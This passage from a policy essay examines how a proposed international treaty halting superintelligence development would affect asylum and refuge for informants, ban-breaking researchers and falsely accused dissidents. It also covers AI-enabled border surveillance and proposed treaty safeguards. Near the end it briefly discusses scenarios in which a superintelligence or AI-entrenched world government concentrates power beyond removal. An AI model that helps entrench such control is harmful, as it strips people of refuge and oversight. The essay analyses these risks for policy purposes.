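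An *enforcement agency* would have its own officers, who could search and arrest people for banned AI work in any country. Scher's warrants are a step towards this, but they cover searches, not arrests. A *world government* would have final authority over everything, including AI. The table applies the five conditions of refuge to each design.

| Condition | Narrow treaty | Enforcement agency | World government |
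|---|---|---|---|
| Separate territory | Yes | Yes, but the agency's officers may enter it | No |
| Freedom to refuse surrender | Yes, unless the treaty removes it | Not on AI charges | No |
| Willingness to admit | A duty for informants, a choice for others | The same, but of little use to someone the agency wants | Only provinces could admit anyone |
| A way out | Depends on the home state and on visas | The same, unless the agency also watches borders | Only from one province to another |
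| Protection after arrival | As good as the host's police | Good against other states, none against the agency | Only against local persecutors |

### An informant

Suppose an engineer in state A discovers that her government is running a hidden data centre. Under a narrow treaty with the draft's asylum clause, she has a strong claim to protection in any other member state. Getting there is difficult, because the government that promised her safe passage is the one breaking its promises. If she reaches state B, B has strong reason to keep her safe.

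Her position is worse if she has evidence that the United States and China are running a secret project together. Every member still owes her asylum. A small state could take her in and refuse to surrender her, but few would want to defy the two governments that control the coalition's chips, inspections and sanctions.

An enforcement agency could help her more than the treaty does if its officers had the power to enter A and escort her out. But if she had caught one of the agency's own inspectors selling confiscated chips, the agency could accuse her of banned research and arrest her in any country. A world government could protect her from a company or a provincial governor, but if she had exposed the world government, she could take her evidence only to its own courts and press.

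### A researcher who broke the ban

A researcher in country A trains a model well above the limit and flees to country B when the police find out. Under UNHCR's handbook, he would normally count as a fugitive from justice, even if he sincerely thinks the ban is wrong, unless A enforced the ban only against its opponents or the sentence was grossly excessive.

Even if he had a claim, Article 1F might exclude him for a serious non-political crime or a crime against humanity. The seriousness of his crime should depend on what he did. A student who slightly overshoots the limit breaks the same rule as a team that sets out to build superintelligence, but is less dangerous. The draft blurs this difference by presuming that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. In a footnote, the draft suggests that governments might treat deliberate attempts to build superintelligence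 "at the expense of the people of Earth" as a crime against humanity.

Officials deciding an asylum claim should not combine the presumption with the footnote, because the presumption applies only for the purposes of the agreement. Article 1F requires serious reasons for considering that this particular man committed the crime, and the crime in the footnote requires deliberate intent. Even if B excluded him, the Convention against Torture would still forbid B to return him to torture.

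B can protect the researcher without letting him continue his research. The draft obliges B to prevent banned work on its own territory, and it could do so without extraditing him, by prosecuting him itself or keeping him away from powerful computers. Other governments might suspect that B wanted his skills, and with some reason, since the United States secretly brought in German rocket engineers to work for it after the Second World War. B could reassure them by letting the coalition's inspectors interview him in B.

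If someone accused of breaking a law on dangerous AI fled from country A to country B, an enforcement agency could arrest him in B. His safety would then depend on where the agency held and tried him, because handing him over to A could expose him to torture. Under a world government he could not flee, but if its courts were fair he would lose nothing he was entitled to. Most people who break a reasonable law have no claim to refuge from it.

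### A dissident falsely accused

Now suppose A charges a computer science lecturer with banned research because she criticised its president. If B sees that the charge is a pretext, she is a refugee. She has committed no crime that could exclude her, and B may not send her back.

B may find it hard to tell whether an accusation is true. A false accusation of running an enormous data centre would be easy to disprove, but banned research can be done on a much smaller scale. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight top-end chips for about half of the new algorithmic ideas behind two leading models. An empty office is therefore weak evidence of innocence, and any machine-learning lecturer will have notes and code that look suspicious to an outsider. In urgent cases, the head of the coalition's technical body could also redraw the limits of restricted research immediately,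 for up to thirty days.

The United States and China would receive everything the technical body knew, while B would get only what the Executive Council thought appropriate. A cautious official in B might also reason that wrongly returning her would destroy one life, whereas wrongly sheltering a real builder of superintelligence might, in the authors' view, endanger everybody. That reasoning would justify returning almost anyone on almost any evidence. B can instead keep her under supervision while it investigates, which deals with the danger without sending her to A.

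An enforcement agency could either protect her or put her in greater danger. Its inspectors might examine her computers and find no banned work, and their finding would carry more weight than B's guess. But if the agency accepted A's file without checking it, she would be unsafe in every country. Correcting the mistake could take years, as it did for Abousfian Abdelrazik after he was put on the UN terrorism list.

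Under a world government, the central courts could free the lecturer if a provincial president wanted to silence her. If the world government itself wanted to silence her, she would need judges it could not easily replace, and she could not wait abroad while they decided.

### Escape from AI surveillance

Refuge can also fail if people cannot reach the states willing to accept them, however many there are. East Germany needed a wall and thousands of guards to keep its people in. A state could use AI to do some of this more cheaply, by recognising faces at railway stations, reading private messages for signs of a plan to leave, and flagging when someone empties a bank account.

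Improvements in detection add up over a journey. Suppose a fugitive must get past five checks. If each has a 5 per cent chance of catching her, she gets through all five about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). If each has a 50 per cent chance, she gets through about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03), even though the countries on the other side are as free and welcoming as before.

Surveillance could also make separate governments act more like one. If thirty-two states screened visa applicants with the same software, or used one shared list of suspected AI researchers, a single false entry could keep an applicant out of all of them. Operation Condor's governments had to build their shared database of exiles in secret, but a coalition against superintelligence would have a respectable reason to build a similar one openly.

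Better technology could instead reduce the need to watch people. Scher describes automated reviews that would read a company's code and report only whether it broke the rules. Scher also expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, and points out that monitoring machines raises fewer objections than monitoring humans. This would benefit the specialists, but once a copied AI model can do banned research, its user no longer needs rare skills, and governments might start to suspect anybody who owns enough chips.

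### Possible safeguards

A treaty could include a non-refoulement clause that applied whatever the charge. The clause would have to name the agency as well as the states, because an agency would not be a party to the Refugee Convention. It should also leave out the security exception in Article 33(2), since officials could describe almost anyone accused of building superintelligence as a danger to security. A host state that thought someone was dangerous could detain or prosecute him instead of returning him. Under a world government, such a clause could prevent a transfer from one province to another, but it could not get anyone out of the government's reach.

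States could also keep a right to refuse surrender in political cases. The traditional political offence exception might not be enough, because English judges denied it to anarchists, and prosecutors would call the builders of superintelligence enemies of all humanity. A better rule would be based on how the requesting state is likely to treat the person. The host could refuse surrender, whatever the offence, if the charge is a pretext or the trial or punishment would be seriously unjust. In return, it would have to investigate the charge and try the suspect itself if the evidence was good enough. Treaties on hijacking and terrorism already contain a similar duty to extradite or prosecute. A host might stage a sham trial to keep a useful scientist, so other members would want to observe the proceedings.

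Outside courts can restrain an authority that needs their cooperation, as European judges did with the UN terrorism list. An AI authority that relied on national police to make arrests would have to satisfy national judges, but one with its own officers and prisons could ignore them. A coalition that wanted to preserve refuge would therefore leave arrests to its members, even if this made enforcement slower.

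Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the authority's powers narrow, and their draft confines it to AI. But that limit could be changed by amendment, and amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees, without ratification by the other members. As long as the council's only members are the United States and China, the two could agree to add a duty to extradite suspects or remove the asylum clause. Their rivalry makes this less likely, and for now it probably protects refuge better than anything in the text. Requiring a large majority of members to approve any new power over individuals would be safer.

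The draft has no end date, although it is meant to last only until superintelligence can be developed safely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. An authority that had become oppressive would then need fresh consent to continue, but oppressive members might well give it, and people in prison could wait years for the term to end. An end date also carries a safety risk, as Finke notes, because companies that expected the limits to lapse could prepare to race ahead.

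Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The draft requires twelve months' notice, and the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. That state would still face attack if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Finke's case for letting states leave therefore weakens as the agreement comes closer to covering every capable country.

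Withdrawing from the agreement frees a state but not the people in it. If A leaves, the lecturer is still in A, and A no longer owes its whistleblowers anything under the treaty. She benefits only if some other state leaves, wants to shelter her, can resist pressure to return her, and is somewhere she can reach.

### Tyranny from a halt or from a race

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the powers in their draft, including the power to track researchers. They reply that the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and it might never be possible to remove them. They argue that a halt would give governments time to work out how to prevent this.

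Some people who share the fear draw the opposite conclusion and want democracies to build superintelligence first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) mentions that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, fears superintelligence could enable enduring totalitarian rule. He has urged the United States to keep its lead over China.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways very rapid technological progress might produce a global government. One country or coalition could become more powerful than all the others combined, or the major powers could agree to stronger common institutions to avoid a race. The constitution of such a government could last an extremely long time, because there would be no rival states and AI could help entrench it. Ilya Somin and Bryan Caplan have similar fears about any world state.

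For refuge alone, the proposed agreement is better than a race to build superintelligence, as long as it stays a narrow treaty. It would leave nearly two hundred governments with their own borders, police and right to refuse extradition, whereas the winner of a race might be able to overrule all of them. A coalition that kept its own ban would also have no superintelligent help in holding on to power. But the comparison with a race does not show that the coalition's powers are safe, and it would be a poor excuse for leaving out protections that are easy to include, such as a non-refoulement clause.

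The agreement might not stay narrow, because its authors think the halt could have to last for decades. They warn that if algorithms kept improving at the recent rate, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Their ban on research is meant to prevent this, so part of the case for monitoring a few thousand researchers is that it avoids monitoring everyone else. If research continued despite the ban, the coalition would have to let its limits fail or start searching people's homes.
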